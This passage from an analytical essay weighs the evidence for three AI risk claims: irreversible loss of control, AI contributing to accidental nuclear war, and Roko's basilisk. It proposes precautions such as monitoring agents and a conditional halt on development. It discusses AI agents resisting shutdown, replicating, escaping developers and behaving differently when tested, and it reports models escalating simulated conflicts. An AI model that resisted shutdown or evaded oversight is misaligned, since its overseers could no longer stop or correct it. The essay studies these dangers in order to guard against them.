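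Other sceptics argue that humanity will have many chances to intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. A superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so it would have a reason to keep them alive until the whole economy ran without them. Long before that, people could refuse to build it, deny it access to weapons or switch it off.

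Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints are worthless, because a superintelligence by definition exceeds people at planning, persuasion and hacking, and would prepare for any attempt to shut it down. But a definition can't show that a system could build chip factories or hide from everyone, and nobody has evidence about a system of that kind. They are more convincing about the early checkpoint, the decision not to build a superintelligence. People would have to recognise the danger in time and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. In May, one OpenAI team saw warning signs that others did not hear about, which is further evidence that people can pass a checkpoint without noticing it.

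According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human failings such as carelessness and malice, so addressing those failings is enough. The communication failure at OpenAI is a good example of such a failing. But staff need to know what to look for, so somebody has to study how control could be lost. Swoboda and colleagues add that if every technological disaster counts as human frailty, the argument is true but gives no guidance on what to do.

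The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. It concerns a possible downside of precaution, not whether the danger is real. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it and point out that politicians have continued to legislate on present harms. Several of them work on AI risk professionally, and one is at the Future of Life Institute, but readers can check the laws they cite in the public record.

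### What the verdict on loss of control justifies

Irreversible loss of control is a grounded possibility, though less well grounded than ozone loss was in 1974. People can describe the mechanism, parts of every step have occurred, and the conditions for it are growing. Sceptics have seriously tried to rule it out and have not succeeded. The case for it is weakest at the last step, where correction is not just late but never happens.

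The argument is not Pascalian, because most published probability estimates are far from tiny, the case holds even if only people alive today count, and developers and governments can do a lot to change the danger. The argument also depends on evidence, as Anthropic's revised rating shows.

Almost any decision rule therefore justifies precautions that take little money or effort. Companies should monitor their agents, isolate them properly, report incidents and let outsiders investigate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tracking early signs such as resistance to shutdown and the ability to replicate. Companies could also rehearse stopping an agent and publish how long it took, which would be more useful than most p(doom) estimates.

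The evidence also supports a conditional halt, in which a developer does not train or run more capable agents until it can show that it would notice and stop its current ones before they did serious damage. OpenAI's decision to lock away one model and delay its training runs suggests that companies can bear such interruptions.

An indefinite worldwide moratorium needs a stronger justification because it would give up large benefits and might fail or have to be enforced in dangerous ways. Its supporters need a defensible estimate of how much danger it would remove. Someone who accepts Jonas's absolute priority would not weigh the lost benefits, but would still have to show that a particular future system could well escape for good, unlike the systems people have so far managed to stop.

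The case for a wider halt would be greatly strengthened if agents kept running after their developer had found them and tried to remove them, or if agents in ordinary use with full safeguards repeatedly broke into computer systems. The case would weaken if several more capable generations misbehaved less and less in realistic tests they could not recognise as tests, especially if researchers could also inspect a model for hidden goals.

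Demanding direct observation of the last step would be unreasonable. Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties may be impossible to obtain responsibly, because no careful laboratory would release an agent to find out whether anyone could stop it. They recommend sustained investment in better tests rather than dismissal or alarm. That was a fair response to evidence about models from mid-2025, but the incidents of 2026 justify the conditional halt as well.

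### AI and accidental nuclear war

The second claim is that AI used in nuclear warning or command could contribute to an unintended war. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Humanity might survive such a war, so it is debatable whether Jonas's axiom applies, but a government can justify precautions against five billion deaths without it.

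False alarms are well documented. In November 1979 data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens as a large Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. In September 1983 sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

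A 1980 report by US senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted 147 false alarms in 18 months, nearly two a week, that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. This rate was observed on old equipment. It doesn't measure how often AI would raise a false alarm or how often anyone would believe it, so there is no usable probability for the AI version.

The mechanism is nevertheless clear. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a warning system on, so developers would have to rely largely on simulations, and the system might fail in unfamiliar conditions, as the Soviet satellites did. Its operators might then trust it too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had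 a favourable view of AI. An officer with minutes to decide is under far greater pressure, although military training may help.

False alarms and excessive trust in automation have both occurred. It is a small extrapolation that they could combine in an AI-assisted nuclear crisis. Experiments with chatbots in war games provide weaker evidence. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, all five language models tested showed some tendency to escalate simulated conflicts, occasionally to the use of nuclear weapons, but those models are now old and no government had trained them for this role.

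The claim is not Pascalian, but it faces a serious opposing possibility, that AI might compare data from many sensors and recognise a false alarm that a tired officer would miss. This is at least as plausible as the danger, so the evidence doesn't justify keeping AI out of warning systems altogether, though it does justify forbidding AI to launch weapons. Supporters of automatic retaliation argue that it would let leaders wait during a crisis, because an enemy could not prevent the response by striking first. But it would also remove the person who might recognise a mistake, as Petrov did.

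This prohibition nearly meets Gardiner's conditions for planning around the worst case, since the probabilities are unknown and a government gives up little except speed. But it can't eliminate accidental war, so minimax regret or a rough comparison of losses supports it better than strict maximin does. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a sensible minimum, but a human who approves whatever the screen shows adds little protection, so governments should also require confirmation from a second type of sensor that does not feed into the same AI.

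The missing number can be partly measured in this case. If false alarms are roughly as common as they were in 1980, a government could run an AI system alongside the existing warning system for a few years, without letting it influence any decision, and count its errors. A low count would support giving AI a larger role in warning. If the AI produced a false alarm that experienced officers believed, that would be a reason to remove AI from that role until somebody had explained the failure. Neither result would justify halting AI development in general.

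### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument about a future superintelligence on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky had founded. Roko argued that a superintelligence that wanted to do as much good as possible would want to have existed sooner. It might therefore punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them, because the expectation of punishment would have motivated them to help. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous. The argument is known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because the threat applies only to people who have heard of it.

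Jonas's rule does not cover this claim, because the punishment would fall on some individuals and would not end humanity. Nobody has a probability for it either, so the case for precaution again depends on the mechanism.

The mechanism fails because, once the AI exists, punishing people cannot make it exist any sooner. It would use resources on torture and gain nothing. Defenders answer with theories of rational choice on which following a policy can benefit you because others have predicted that you will. A country might carry out a threatened retaliation for that reason, even when the retaliation no longer helps. But such a policy can influence only people who can predict it. Someone in 2010 who imagined a vengeful superintelligence had no access to its design, and would have had the same thoughts whatever the real system later decided. People can also ignore such threats, and an AI gains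 nothing from a policy of punishing people who would have ignored it.

The other steps are no better supported. The AI would have to reconstruct people who may have died long before, from whatever records survived, and a copy's suffering would have to be a reason for the original person to act. Nobody has observed any of this, and no measurable condition is bringing it closer. The scenario requires more capable AI, but so do countless others.

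Those other stories include the opposite one, in which a future AI punishes people who rushed to create it, because they gambled with everyone's lives. In another, it punishes those who gave in to threats. Nothing makes these stories less plausible than Roko's, so by Hansson's test they cancel out. The claim is also Pascalian, because there is no evidence for it and its strength doesn't depend on any.

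Acting on Roko's argument would mean helping to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. That would increase the danger of losing control of it, and there is real evidence for that danger. So the claim justifies no precaution, not even monitoring. Decision theorists may find the argument interesting, and anyone it frightens deserves a clear explanation of why it fails.

Changing this verdict would require a sound argument that a capable AI would use resources to punish people for past conduct it could no longer influence. It would also require a reason to expect the AI to punish those who refused to help rather than those who helped.
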